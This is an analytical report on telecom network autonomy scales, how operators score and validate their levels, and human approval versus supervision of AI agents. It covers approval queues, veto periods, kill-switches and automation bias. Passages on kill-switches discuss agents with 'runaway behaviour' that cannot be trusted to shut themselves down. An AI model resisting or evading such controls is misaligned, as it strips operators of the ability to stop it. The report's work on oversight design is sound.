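However, ETSI's categories are not a reliable guide to oversight, because one table in the report has machines making most decisions at Category 3, while another assigns analysis and decision-making in that category to the operator. The report is clearer about emergencies. ETSI expects a network to manage itself in normal conditions but to need manual intervention during complex faults or attacks. This is the closest any of the telecom scales comes to the fallback in J3016.

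NGMN Alliance's *Cloud-Native Next Chapter* (March 2026) defines the newest scale, which differs from the earlier ones by grading how ready an operator is to use AI. Its five levels of AI adoption build on a maturity model from the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, an open-source software organisation, and set requirements for staff, processes and technology. The table gives some of the uses at each level and some of the conditions for moving up.

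| Adoption level | Example of use | Condition for moving up |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundational | Drafting documents and summarising tickets | Approved policy on AI use; scanning for personal data |
| 2. Workflow | Sorting tickets in the NOC; drafting change requests | Signed models; defined targets for quality and speed |
| 3. Partially autonomous | Assessing the risk of a change, with human approval | Automatic rollback; detection of declining model performance |
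| 4. Fully autonomous | Repairing low-risk incidents automatically | Documented loops classified by risk; no top-priority safety incidents for several quarters |
| 5. Optimised enterprise | Autonomous operations with human oversight | None; improvement continues |

The level names overstate the autonomy in the examples. At Level 4, called "fully autonomous", automatic repair covers only low-risk incidents, and AI recommendations for radio policy still go through a human in the loop. The level numbers also don't match TM Forum's. An operator could reach TM Forum's Level 3 in fault management with rules its engineers wrote, while its use of language models remained at adoption Level 1.

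The conditions for moving up the NGMN Alliance's adoption scale are its useful part, because they require evidence. TM Forum's levels describe what the software does, and an operator can reach one without showing how often the software has been wrong. To move beyond adoption Level 4, an operator needs a record free of serious safety incidents. However, the NGMN Alliance doesn't specify how many quarters that record must cover, and a record without incidents proves little if the automated loops have rarely acted.

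### Whether AI agents have made the levels outdated

All the scales except NGMN's adoption levels predate agents built on language models. In Fierce Network's *How automated are operator networks today* (2026), Gabriele Di Piazza of Blue Planet, which sells network automation software, accepts that the levels remain valid in theory but points out that software can now generate configurations, interpret intents and act on them. Operators could validate earlier models over time, whereas an agent may invent facts or make a small error that grows as later steps build on it. He thinks operators must "restart the level of trust" and may not move neatly from one level to the next.

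TM Forum's levels grade tasks, whatever technology performs them. If software chooses the rollback, the decision counts as the software's, whether it used a two-line rule or a language model. The NGMN Alliance applies the levels unchanged to AI agents in its August 2026 document. Since those agents use older programs as tools, a single scenario may contain both an agent and software that engineers validated years ago, which would be hard to grade on a scale based on technology.

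This reply works for the 3GPP table but less well for TM Forum's descriptions, which mention technology and have AI generating the rules at Level 4. It also doesn't answer most of Di Piazza's point. If an operator replaces a tested repair program with an agent that performs the same tasks, the level stays the same, but the old program's years of correct repairs are not evidence that the agent is reliable. Replacing the language model inside the agent raises the same problem on a smaller scale.

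The sensible response is to move the agent from level 7 back to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, where it needs approval to act, until it has its own track record. But requiring approval can reduce an operator's claim from Level 4 to Level 3 network autonomy, so operators that advertise their level have a reason to skip this period.

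## How a network's level is scored, and the scores so far

An operator that announces a level such as 3.6 has filled in a questionnaire about one scenario. TM Forum's method turns the answers into a weighted average, which the operator can submit for validation. Because the score is an average across all tasks, it can be high even if engineers still approve and carry out every repair.

### The questionnaire

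TM Forum's *Autonomous Network Levels Evaluation Methodology v1.2.0 (IG1252)* (2023) sets out the general method for grading all or part of a network. Applying the levels took operators a lot of time because they had to choose what to evaluate and break the work down into tasks, according to TM Forum's *GB1059 Autonomous Network Level Evaluation Tool (ANLET) v1.0.0*. ANLET gives them ready-made questionnaires instead. In 2024, two dozen operators used it to assess fault management in their radio and core networks. The first results showed that the questions needed refining before scores could be compared, so TM Forum standardised the questions, according to its *Telco industry further standardizes autonomous network assessment*. The tool has since grown to cover 17 scenarios, according to TM Forum's *Telcos spell out importance of collaboration and metrics*.

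The operator starts by picking a scenario. For radio fault management, TM Forum's *GB1059A RAN Fault Management Questionnaire v2.0.0* (2024) recommends that first- and second-level engineers answer the questions with automation experts. They choose from options that run from A, the most autonomous, to D. TM Forum's *GB1059D IP Network Fault Management Questionnaire v1.0.0* also asks for evidence whenever an operator picks A or B.

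*RAN Fault Management Level Assessment*, from the Taiwanese operator Chunghwa Telecom, reproduces all eight questions of the radio questionnaire in full. The level table doesn't separate approval from supervision, but the wording of the questions partly does. In the question about choosing a repair, option A means that the software evaluates the possible repairs and chooses the best one. Option B means that the software evaluates several repairs but a person must confirm the choice (human-in-the-loop). Option C means that people evaluate the repairs and decide. Even a network with perfect answers still needs people, because option A on intent requires them to confirm the targets and policies that the software generates.

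The core network questionnaire, which China Mobile (2025) reproduces in an assessment of its network in Guangdong province, also sets thresholds for accuracy. Top marks for diagnosis require software to handle at least 95 per cent of faults with an average accuracy above 90 per cent. A network can therefore get top marks even if almost one in ten of the software's diagnoses is wrong. The options in the radio questionnaire include no accuracy figure.

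### From letters to a score

Each question has a weight, and each letter is worth a number of points. The score is the sum of the weights multiplied by the points:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Operators' published assessments give the weights, but TM Forum has not made public how many points each letter earns. The table shows the answers behind two results. Chunghwa Telecom's answers cover its whole radio network. The other answers, from TM Forum's *ANLAV Report* (2025) on the Philippine operator Globe, cover one type of fault, the failure of a site's external power supply.

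| Question | Weight | Chunghwa Telecom | Globe, as claimed | Globe, after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning intent into targets and policies | 10% | B | A | B |
| Collecting data and filtering alarms | 10% | A | A | A |
| Predicting faults | 15% | A | A | A |
| Identifying faults and their impact | 20% | A | B | B |
| Locating the cause | 20% | A | B | B |
| Generating repairs | 10% | B | A | A |
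| Choosing a repair | 10% | A | A | A |
| Carrying out the repair | 5% | A | A | A |
| Score | | 3.7 | 3.37 | Not published separately |

These results allow a rough estimate of the missing points. NBN Co received an A in every area and a score of 4.0, so an A is presumably worth 4 points. Chunghwa Telecom's As carry 80 per cent of the weight, so they contribute 3.2 points. Its two Bs carry the other 20 per cent and account for the remaining 0.5, so a B is worth about 2.5 points on average.

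An operator can also divide a scenario into types of fault and weight them by how often they occur. Globe counted 63,054 faults between January and October 2025, of which 42,720 were external power failures. It gave environmental faults, most of them power failures, a weight of 70 per cent. Equipment faults got 15 per cent, communications faults 13 and security faults 2. Its claimed score was:

0.15 × 3.37 + 0.13 × 3.66 + 0.70 × 3.37 + 0.02 × 3.40 = 3.41

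The same score can represent different amounts of automation in different scenarios. China Mobile's Guangdong network scored 3.6 for both fault management and stability in its core. Bs, the second-best answers, carried 20 per cent of the weight in fault management and 40 per cent in stability. A B must therefore have been worth about 2 points in fault management and about 3 in stability.

The weights matter more for human oversight than the points do. In the radio questionnaire, choosing a repair and carrying it out make up only 15 per cent of the score. Even if engineers did both by hand and the operator earned no points for either, it could still score 3.4 with an A on everything else. Yet in the level table, Level 0 is the only level at which people carry out every change.

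Guangdong's core network comes close to this case. In its assessment, China Mobile says the network scored 3.6 because people must still confirm and implement each solution by hand. It plans to remove this manual step in 2027. Chunghwa Telecom's radio network has a similar score of 3.7, but its software predicts which base stations will develop software faults within seven days and restarts them at three in the morning. If a restart doesn't work, an alarm alerts the maintenance staff. Guangdong's arrangement is human-in-the-loop and Chunghwa's is human-on-the-loop, a difference that can be seen only in the individual answers.

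### What a validation checks

Operators can announce their own ANLET scores or have them checked by the Autonomous Network Level Assessment Validation service (ANLAV), which TM Forum opened in June 2025. According to TM Forum's *DTW Ignite* (2025), only certified evaluators may submit scores. Some of these evaluators work for companies that help operators automate, such as IBM. TM Forum then reviews the evidence for each question, mostly screenshots and process diagrams, and decides whether it supports the letter claimed.

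The first review cut Globe's score from 3.41 to 3.23. Globe had claimed an A on intent for most types of fault. The reviewer lowered this to B after finding that the chain from alarm to ticket to closed work order was well automated, but finding no business goal that the software had translated into targets. The reviewer also lowered the answer on how software works out the effects of a fault in the fronthaul, the link between a base station's radio units and its processing equipment, because Globe's software seemed to follow fixed rules about how the network fits together and an A requires something more intelligent.

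Other parts of the review were lenient. Globe's best evidence of automatic repair was software that detects a dead cell, adjusts the neighbouring cells to cover the gap and checks that performance has improved. The reviewer accepted an A for choosing repairs to power failures as well, but noted "no clear evidence of optimal solution selection" and asked whether the software ever compares alternatives, such as starting a generator or sending a technician. Power failures dominate the score, so this grade has a large effect on it. For expired security keys, the reviewer accepted an A for generating and choosing a repair, although the software only warned its user. This grade hardly affects the total, and Globe had recorded no such faults.

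A document review can establish that a function exists, but it is poor at showing how often the function works. TM Forum has begun to add tests on live networks, and in March 2026 it made the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government think-tank, its partner for such tests in China (TM Forum, 2026). The first commercial result for a core network followed in November, according to PR Newswire's *China Unicom Completes the World's First Standardized Live-Network Assessment of Autonomous Networks* (2026). China Unicom scored 3.8 for fault management. The testers confirmed that 98.3 per cent of diagnoses had succeeded by using its operating records, which are much better evidence than a screenshot. The announcement gives no success rate for repairs, although a wrong repair does more harm to customers than a failed diagnosis.

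### What a Level 4 validation covers

Denmark's TDC NET was the first operator to pass a validation. TM Forum's *Validated Progress, Proven Value* (2025) includes its June 2025 result, which was for energy efficiency in the radio network. TDC NET had been using Ericsson's software to predict and manage cells' energy use since May 2024. The software cut the energy needed to carry a gigabyte of data by roughly 5 per cent in the part of the network it covered, according to Converge Digest's *Ericsson and TDC NET achieve Level 4 autonomy certification from TM Forum*.

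NBN Co's score of 4.0 in June 2026 covers service assurance for a single service. Its supplier, Ericsson (2026), describes the aim as maintaining data speeds on the fixed wireless network, which reaches 800,000 homes and businesses by radio, many of them in regional Australia. Speeds can fall because of atmospheric ducting, a weather condition that bends radio signals. An AI agent turns the operator's goal into tasks, monitors and predicts drops in speed, and isolates their cause. It then generates possible remedies, evaluates them and applies one, which can be rolled back automatically.

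The validation leaves out most of what NBN Co's engineers do, including replacing broken equipment, planning new sites, upgrading software and running the company's other access networks.

Ericsson says the agent works without human intervention in the "standard operational flow" but doesn't define that term. Its list of automatic steps includes fallback and rollback, so the flow probably covers cases where a remedy fails and the software reverses it. It likely excludes cases where the rollback itself fails, where the agent cannot find a cause, or where the remedy needs a technician or a change in another domain. A person presumably takes over in those cases, but the announcement doesn't say who, or how quickly. Its closing notes state that the system needs no human intervention, without limiting the claim to the standard flow.

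The announcement also has no figures for how many ducting events the agent has handled, how often it chose a wrong remedy, or how much speed customers regained. The 4.0 score is therefore good evidence that software can perform every task in this scenario, but weak evidence of how reliably it does so.

A validation can also cover less than a whole scenario. Voice&Data's *Ericsson, DNB advance autonomous 5G network operations in Malaysia* (2026) reports that Digital Nasional Berhad, which runs a national 5G network in Malaysia, has a partial Level 4 validation for radio fault management. The validation covers equipment, communications and environmental faults, three of the five categories in the assessment. The company says these account for 98 per cent of its daily incidents. These categories are a reasonable place to start, but the remaining 2 per cent may well include the unusual faults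 that most need an engineer.

### The scores of 45 operators

The consultancy Bain, which works with TM Forum on the tool, analysed the ANLET results of 45 operators from 2024 to 2026. Energy efficiency, service assurance and network optimisation scored highest, averaging 3.9, though few operators had assessed network optimisation. Fault management averaged 2.7. Network change management, which covers changes to equipment and settings, such as those for new services and upgrades, averaged only 1.9.

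Bain blames the low score for change management on old support systems, equipment from several vendors and data scattered across departments. The greater risk of a bad change probably contributes too. A laboratory result supports Bain's explanation. *Release of the Autonomous Networks Level 4 Industry Blueprint*, from the test lab EANTC, describes an earlier test in which EANTC graded Huawei's routers and management software 4.0 for setting up a specific set of IP services. The test used new equipment from one vendor, whereas an operator has to make changes across everything it has bought over many years.

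These averages almost certainly overstate the autonomy of networks in general. The operators volunteered, could choose which scenarios to assess, and graded themselves. None was based in North America. TM Forum had validated and published only about 40 of the assessments, from 13 operators. Bain itself puts most operators worldwide at Level 1 to 2 across all their domains and tasks. Comparisons between scenarios are also inexact because a B is worth more in some questionnaires than in others, but this is very unlikely to explain the whole gap between 3.9 and 1.9.

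The trend is similarly uncertain. Bain finds that the average rose by about 1.1 points between 2024 and 2025, to 3.7, but some of this could come from changes in which operators took part and which scenarios they picked. The Thai operator AIS validated the same scenario twice, which allows a cleaner comparison. Its score for radio fault management rose from 3.2 in October 2024 to 3.8 in November 2025.

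### Why other figures differ

By November 2026, TM Forum had issued 53 Level 4 certifications to 20 operators, up from 15 certifications and six operators a year earlier, according to TelecomTV's *Asia leads the way towards the autonomous, AI-native telco* (2026). Asian operators hold 87 per cent of the 53. The total of 48 certificates in TM Forum (2025) is not comparable with the 15, because it includes certificates for Levels 2 and 3.

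Surveys of whole operators show much lower levels. In TM Forum's March 2026 survey of 125 people at 80 companies, 21 per cent said their company was at Level 3 or above overall. The figure was 19 per cent a year earlier, and a difference that small could easily be chance. In the IBM Institute for Business Value's *Navigating autonomous networks*, a study with TM Forum, only 6 per cent of operators reported Level 4, and the average level across network domains was 1.9. The share is higher for selected domains, where Bain's *Accelerating autonomous networks* reports that 20 per cent of surveyed operators had reached Level 4 or 5.

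The figures differ mostly because a certification covers one scenario, while the surveys cover everything an operator runs. An operator can hold two Level 4 certifications and still be at Level 2 overall, as Telecoms Tech News (2026) explains.

The surveys still conflict with each other. An Accenture study cited by Fierce Network put 79 per cent of operators at Level 0 or 1, which leaves at most 21 per cent at Level 2 or above. TM Forum says most operators are between Levels 2 and 3. Both describe whole operators, so they cannot both be right about the same population. The surveys may have covered different companies, and their respondents had no agreed way to combine dozens of scenarios into one level.

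### Whether operators overstate their level

At an industry conference in London in 2026, executives of Blue Planet, an automation software company, accused operators of "spin doctoring". Kailem Anderson told Fierce Network that operators had probably inflated their public claims to between Level 3 and Level 4. He said one extremely large North American carrier had privately acknowledged being between Level 1 and Level 2. His colleague Gabriele Di Piazza objected to counting the automation of a single function as Level 4, which in his view should mean automation across several layers of the network.

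Blue Planet benefits if operators believe they still have a lot to buy, and nobody outside the company can check a private conversation. Di Piazza's objection also conflicts with the published definition, which applies Level 4 to selected scenarios. TM Forum has a separate maturity model for the whole enterprise, and its *IG1403 Comparing AOMM and Autonomous Network Levels Evaluations v1.2.0* distinguishes that model from ANLET. An operator that claims Level 4 for radio energy saving is using the scale as its designers intended. It misleads people only if it leaves out the scenario and lets them assume the whole network has reached Level 4.

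The reply does not answer the more serious charge that operators grade even the single scenario too generously. People with no automation software to sell have made this charge too. Qian Bing, a research director at China Telecom, told a TM Forum event that every operator would reach Level 4 by 2025 if operators assessed themselves without outside review. He also wanted assessments to consider whether customers had noticed any improvement. EANTC, which had endorsed TM Forum's guide to Level 4, wondered whether operators would fill in the questionnaires conservatively or with their marketing in mind. TM Forum itself has found ANLET too subjective and too high-level, according to Fierce Network, and is revising it.

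Validation reduces the problem, as Globe's lower score shows, and live tests should reduce it further. But neither can correct for operators choosing which results to submit. An operator that scores 3.8 for saving energy and 1.9 for managing changes has an incentive to validate and announce only the first.

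## Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop: approving actions or supervising them

The two forms of oversight differ in what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the software waits for approval before it acts, whereas with a human on the loop, it goes ahead unless the person steps in.

The test applies to each kind of action rather than to a whole system. The same AI agent may restart a base station by itself but wait for permission to restart part of the core network. The result depends on how the software behaves, not on the written procedure. If a procedure tells engineers to check every restart but the software doesn't wait for the check, the operator is supervising restarts rather than approving them.

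### Where the terms come from

The distinction between "in" and "on" the loop became familiar through the debate on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by how much people are involved. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and use force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does both by itself while an operator watches and can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input.

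In its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft, the US Air Force had already described a move from approving actions towards supervising them. It expected people increasingly to monitor decisions instead of making them, while keeping the authority to override the system, according to Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009). Colonel Brandon Baker later told Air & Space Forces Magazine that one practical reason was that a pilot could be in charge of a fleet of small drones instead of flying a single aircraft, though a person would still decide on airstrikes. Telecom operators have much the same reason, since they have far more alarms than engineers.

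Human Rights Watch classed an on-the-loop weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision was too limited to matter. It also reported doubts about the supervision of some defensive systems, which it classed as automatic rather than fully autonomous. For example, the operator of C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, has about half a second to veto a decision. Operators can also have little time to approve an action. Israel's Iron Dome fired only on an operator's command, but the operator had to give it almost immediately for the interception to work.

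The European Union's expert group on AI brought the terms into civilian policy with its 2019 ethics guidelines, which describe three approaches to oversight. Human-in-the-loop means that people can intervene in every decision cycle, which the group considered often neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop means that people intervene during the system's design and monitor it in operation. Human-in-command means that people oversee the system's wider effects and decide whether and when to use it.

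Usage still varies. *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?* (Cowen and Williams, 2021), a military paper, defines a person in the loop as having complete control to start or stop the automation, and a person on the loop as controlling only its planning. An engineer with a stop button is therefore in the loop by this definition but on the loop by Human Rights Watch's.

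The NGMN Alliance defined both terms for telecoms in its August 2026 document on AI agents. Human-in-the-loop means that people have a role inside a closed loop, such as approving actions. Human-on-the-loop means that they have a role only in exceptional circumstances. These definitions are based on how often people take part, whereas the test above is based on what happens without them. The two usually agree, but they differ when an agent encounters an unusual fault and waits for an engineer to decide. The NGMN wording suggests a human on the loop because the circumstances are exceptional, but the test above puts the engineer in the loop because nothing happens until they answer. It is clearer to say that the operator requires approval for unusual faults and supervises the rest.

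### Five ways to divide the work

The two terms cover at least five working arrangements. The table shows how each would work for the base station that hung after a software update, where the proposed repair is to restore the old software.

| Arrangement | Sequence of steps | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Software diagnoses the fault and proposes the rollback; an engineer decides, then starts the repair | The station stays down |
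| Approval of each action | Software prepares the rollback and stops; an engineer approves it; software carries it out and checks the result | The station stays down |
| Action after a veto period | Software announces the rollback and starts a countdown; an engineer can cancel; software acts when time runs out | The rollback goes ahead |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Software starts immediately and reports each step; an engineer can stop it; software finishes and checks the result | The rollback goes ahead |
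| Action within policy limits | Software compares the rollback with its limits; it acts if the rollback is inside them and asks an engineer if not | The rollback goes ahead only if it is inside the limits |

In a recommendation-only system, the engineer sees a diagnosis, a proposed repair and, if the system is good, the evidence for both. The only time pressure comes from the outage. This is the safest arrangement against a faulty agent because the agent doesn't need access to change the network. It fails when nobody reads the recommendation or when the engineer makes a mistake while carrying it out.

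When an engineer must approve a change, the request should show exactly what the software will do, including which station it affects and which software version it will load. A vague request such as "restore service at this site" is dangerous because the engineer may approve one thing while the software does another. Approval has no fixed deadline, but a request can become outdated. If an engineer approves the rollback after 40 minutes and a colleague has already fixed the station another way, the software will interrupt a working station. The software should check the station again before acting, or let old requests expire. Approval also commonly fails when the queue of requests is long or the engineer approves everything.

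A veto period shows the engineer the same information with a countdown, perhaps of two minutes. The operator sets its length, and every repair takes at least that much longer. This fails when the engineer is busy, because the software goes ahead unless the engineer objects. An engineer who checked the rollback and agreed leaves the same record as one who never saw the message, both for the software and for anyone who reads the log later. A "hold" button helps because an engineer who suspects a problem can pause the countdown and take more time to decide.

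An engineer monitoring an action live can intervene only while it is running, and noticing a problem uses up some of that time. A four-second restart is too short for the engineer to step in. But if the update has hung 40 stations and the software restores them five at a time, the engineer can stop the software after the first bad batch. Operators can make supervision more useful by slowing an action down or splitting it up. The main failures are stopping too late and stopping halfway through a step, the second of which may leave a station without working software.

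With policy limits, engineers see only the exceptions and a log of everything else. The limits might allow the software to restore one station at a time, and only to a version that has already run there for a week. Engineers have no time to prevent an action inside the limits, though they may be able to undo it. When an action falls outside the limits, they have as long to decide as they would if they approved every action. The worst failure is a wrong action inside the limits, since nobody looks at it until customers suffer. An engineer who receives an exception hasn't followed the case, and so depends heavily on the agent's handover.

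### Which levels allow which arrangement

Neither TM Forum nor 3GPP assigns these arrangements to levels. The assignments in the table below are inferred from how the two bodies divide tasks between people and software, and from the NGMN Alliance allowing human approval of high-risk steps at Level 4. The table assumes that software makes the change once someone has chosen it, as every level from 2 upwards requires.

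| Arrangement | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Approval of each action | Yes | Yes | High-risk steps only | No |
| Action after a veto period | Fixed rules only | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Live monitoring with a stop control | Fixed rules only | Yes | Yes | Optional |
| Action within policy limits | Fixed rules only | Yes | Yes | No exceptions, in principle |

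Level 3 allows all five because people and software share the decision and the standards don't specify how they share it. Level 4 allows at least three. An operator could replace approval with a two-minute veto period and stay at Level 3, but actions would then go ahead when nobody is at the desk instead of waiting for approval.

The NGMN Alliance associates today's partially and conditionally autonomous networks with people "in the loop at least for approvals". This is a fair description of common practice, but Level 3 does not require human approval.

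### How much reviewing a shift can do

Approval works only if engineers have time to check what they approve. The time needed each hour is:

review minutes = actions per hour × minutes per review

As an example with invented figures, suppose two engineers do nothing but review proposed actions, and a proper review takes six minutes on average. Together they have time for 20 reviews an hour.

| Actions per hour | Review minutes needed | Engineers needed | Result with two engineers |
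|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 90 | 1.5 | Average wait of about 8 minutes |
| 18 | 108 | 1.8 | Average wait of about 26 minutes |
| 19 | 114 | 1.9 | Average wait of about 56 minutes |
| 40 | 240 | 4 | Backlog grows by 20 an hour, or reviews shrink to 3 minutes |
| 240 | 1,440 | 24 | Backlog grows by 220 an hour, or reviews shrink to 30 seconds |

The waiting times come from the standard formula for a queue with two servers, which assumes that requests arrive at random and that some reviews take much longer than others. At 15 requests an hour, the engineers are busy only three quarters of the time, yet the average request waits 8 minutes and then takes another 6 to review. An operator that wants failed base stations back in service within ten minutes would often miss that target at this rate, even if every approval were correct. Going from 15 to 19 requests an hour adds about a quarter to the work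 and makes the wait seven times as long.

Above 20 requests an hour, the queue keeps growing. At 40, a backlog of 160 builds up over an eight-hour shift, and a new request would then wait eight hours. Engineers will probably review faster to keep up. They can handle 40 requests an hour by spending three minutes on each, and 240 by spending 30 seconds. Thirty seconds is long enough to read a request but not to open the station's log. Approval at that speed delays the repair and puts an engineer's name on it without adding a real check.

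The EU's data protection supervisor warns in its guidance on automated decisions that adding a person does not by itself produce better outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions (EDPS, 2025). It attributes many of the failures to poor implementation and people's lack of control over the system.

The number of reviews can also rise far above the average. A faulty update could hang 200 stations in an hour, so demand for reviews would peak just when approval matters most. Engineers could approve one plan for all 200 rollbacks, which would take far less time, but a mistake in that plan would affect every station.

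Sending engineers only the exceptions reduces their load, but perhaps not by enough. If one in ten of the 240 hourly actions falls outside the software's limits, the two engineers receive 24 requests an hour, which take 144 minutes to review, and they have only 120. Exceptions also tend to be harder than routine cases, and at 15 minutes each they would need six engineers. TM Forum reports that, in early results, its *Agentic NOC* project reduced the number of incidents escalated to people by around 40 per cent. The same reduction would take the invented operator from 40 requests an hour to 24, which is still too many for two engineers.

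Adding staff does not help if the veto period is shorter than the time a review takes. If a proper check takes six minutes and the countdown lasts two, no engineer can finish in time, even with only one action a day. Live monitoring is limited instead by the number of actions running at once. If there are 240 actions an hour and each takes three minutes, 12 are running at any moment on average, so each of the two engineers has to follow six.

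A guide from TeckNexus proposes four ways to keep review from becoming rubber-stamping: sampling actions, rotating reviewers, limiting how many cases they receive, and adding friction to the interface. Volume limits most directly reduce each reviewer's workload, but the operator must decide what happens to actions above the limit. Making them wait only moves the backlog elsewhere. Sampling has a less obvious drawback, because actions outside the sample go ahead without approval.

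### Overrides and kill-switches

Engineers need different controls for different failures. A stop control halts one action, while an override replaces the software's decision with the engineer's own. Rollback undoes a change the software has already made. A kill-switch takes the agent itself out of service.

The NGMN Alliance wants operators to have kill-switches, fallback modes, and consoles from which engineers can intervene. It adds that activating the kill-switch should start a controlled shutdown and must not simply crash the agent. The shutdown should protect the live network and save all operational data, including logs.

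Suppose an agent is restoring old software on 40 base stations when an engineer discovers that the old version has a security flaw. The agent has finished 15 stations and is halfway through the sixteenth. If it dies at that moment, the sixteenth station may have no working software, and the engineers may not know which others have changed. Any unrelated faults the agent was handling would also have nobody working on them. The NGMN Alliance does not set out the steps of an orderly shutdown, but one that meets its aims could work as follows:

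1. The agent stops accepting new tasks.
2. It finishes or reverses the step in progress, whichever is safer.
3. The access system withdraws its permission to change the network.
4. Engineers receive a list of completed changes and unfinished tasks.
5. The logs stay available for investigation.

This sequence assumes that the agent still follows instructions. The NGMN Alliance's reasons for using the switch include security breaches and runaway behaviour, and in those cases it would be reckless to rely on the agent to shut itself down. A separate system should control the agent's access and be able to cut it off immediately, even if that leaves one station half-updated. The Alliance also recommends granting access only when an agent needs it and letting it expire on a timer. This makes inaction safer, because the agent loses its power to act if nobody does anything.

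Software can also activate the switch automatically, such as when a performance figure crosses a threshold. This protects the network when nobody is watching, but only against problems that whoever set the threshold anticipated. It can also shut down the agent unnecessarily. For example, traffic from a stadium crowd could push the figure past the threshold just when the network most needs the agent.

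Once the agent stops, someone or something else has to do its work. Two engineers cannot take over 240 actions an hour, so a kill-switch without a fallback mode may turn one fault into many. The older rule-based programs that agents use as tools are an obvious fallback, provided they can run without the agent.

The NGMN Alliance says that many of the interfaces people would need to approve actions and intervene do not exist yet, and that current standards do not seem to cover kill-switches fully. TeckNexus recommends testing both the rollback path and the human override before an agent goes into production, and testing the override under real time pressure. The time pressure matters because an override that works in a calm demonstration may be too slow during an outage.

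### What operators and vendors say they do

In 2026 the industry broadly agrees that operators must keep control of their agents, but companies differ on when a person should step in. Cisco's Tom Foottit told RCR Wireless News, for its series *The Agentic Network*, that most of Cisco's customers want an open loop, in which they can validate a recommendation before implementing it. Cisco is therefore building tools that suggest a repair, attach a confidence score and leave people to validate it. Cisco's *Optimizing NOC Operations Through an Agentic Approach* describes a longer-term vision of "dark" operations centres that are fully autonomous or need minimal human oversight.

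Nokia would move people away from approving individual actions sooner. Oguz Sunay, its chief technology officer for AI and autonomous networks, says in Fierce Network's *AI agents raise new control questions for telecom networks* that human judgement belongs "at the governance and approval layer, rather than at every routine decision". Operators would authorise agents for specific actions, and a governance layer would prevent local automation from overriding wider goals for the service. In practice, people would supervise routine work or set policy limits on it. In the same article, Samsung's Arjun Nanjundappa gives an example of such a limit, under which an agent may only modify one network slice (a separate virtual network for particular services) or restart one network function.

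Customers may still ask to approve actions partly because they cannot see how the software reached its answer. Nokia's Renata Silva blames this opacity for much of the slow progress in network automation, according to TeckNexus. Operations teams have to trust recommendations they cannot question, while remaining accountable for the results. Approval doesn't solve this problem, because an engineer who cannot question a recommendation cannot properly review it.

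Philippe Ensarguet of the operator Orange told RCR Wireless News (2026) that agents should first assist people, then recommend actions, then act within defined boundaries, and eventually coordinate operations across domains. The operator should earn trust and prove the business value at each step. Laurent Leboucher, Orange's chief technology officer and the NGMN Alliance's chairman, wants guardrails that bring people in when necessary. He also accepts that operators will have to take calculated risks, according to THD's *NGMN appelle à une harmonisation de l’industrie pour libérer le potentiel*.

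In *Telecoms operators need a governance-first approach to AgenticOps*, Sukrit Kalia of the Omani operator Omantel ties an agent's autonomy to how much damage it can do. Agents are only allowed to advise on high-risk changes to the core network, but they can do low-risk, reversible work such as load balancing fully autonomously. People keep the authority to override agents at every level of autonomy. But Kalia also says agents can already operate infrastructure faster than teams can supervise them in real time. For the fastest actions, then, people can only override an agent by undoing the result or changing what it may do next.

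These are statements of intent more than evidence of practice. TeckNexus' *AI Agents in Telecom* offers better evidence, because it checks deployments at 50 operators against earnings calls, analyst reports and other named sources. At 54 per cent of the operators, a person carries out every action that an agent recommends. At 42 per cent, agents complete routine work alone and people handle only exceptions, and one operator has gone further. TeckNexus concludes that none of the 50 has removed the human from the loop, since all of them have someone review exceptions and non-routine decisions before they take effect.

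That conclusion does not fit two of its own examples. The Emirati group e& has run a fully autonomous shop without staff since 2023, and Virgin Media O2's voice agent "Daisy" keeps telephone scammers talking for more than 40 minutes without a human picking up. Neither changes a network, and the conclusion holds better for systems that do. TeckNexus found six leading programmes for network operations, at China Mobile, Deutsche Telekom, Liberty Global, stc and Vodafone Türkiye, and none was fully autonomous. Network agents had somewhat more autonomy than customer-service agents, more than 80 per cent of which were at the two lowest levels of autonomy.

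The 54 per cent figure also covers only AI agents, so it does not mean that engineers carry out every automatic change in those networks. Older closed loops have long adjusted radio settings in less than a second, too fast for anyone to approve. Many operators therefore require more human involvement with a new agent than with the older software beside it, which is reasonable while the agent has little track record.

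## How well people approve and supervise automated systems

Approval and supervision both depend on the engineer noticing when the software is wrong. Experiments in other fields suggest that people often miss such errors, and that they tend to handle a failure worse when the software was doing more of the work beforehand. Approvers typically fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, and supervisors by noticing a problem late or having lost the skill to take over.

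### Accepting a wrong answer and noticing too late

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Suppose a faulty power unit causes a base station to fail, but an AI agent attributes the failure to last night's software update. The engineer sees a plausible diagnosis, the time of the update and a proposed rollback. The agent has been right for weeks, so the engineer approves the rollback without opening the power log.

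The supervisor's failure can develop more slowly. If a station's transmitter weakens over several days, a closed loop may adjust the neighbouring cells to fill the gap. Customers notice little until those cells run out of capacity, and the engineer then has to fix a problem that the adjustments had hidden. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe the same problem in an airliner. The autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the pilot did not know about it, and the jet fell thousands of feet before the crew regained control.

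Kaber and Endsley, who study how people work with automation, regard both supervisors and people who only accept or reject a computer's actions as "out of the loop". In telecom, an approver is a human in the loop, because the term describes whether the software waits for the person. Kaber and Endsley use the term to describe whether the person is doing the work, and therefore knows what state the system is in. By their definition, an engineer who approves rollbacks all day can be out of the loop even though the software waits for each approval.

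The approver's problem is becoming more common in telecoms as agents take over diagnosis. TeckNexus' *When AI Agents Diagnose and a Human Just Signs Off* discusses agents from Nokia and Google Cloud that diagnose a fault and propose a complete repair. It argues that reviewing such a proposal is like proofreading and catches fewer errors than working through the problem from scratch. It adds that engineers check carefully at first but relax once the agent has been right often enough, and that most agents present wrong answers as confidently as right ones. The article is an opinion piece with no data, but if it is right, engineers become less likely to catch an agent's mistakes as the agent improves.

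### Bainbridge's argument

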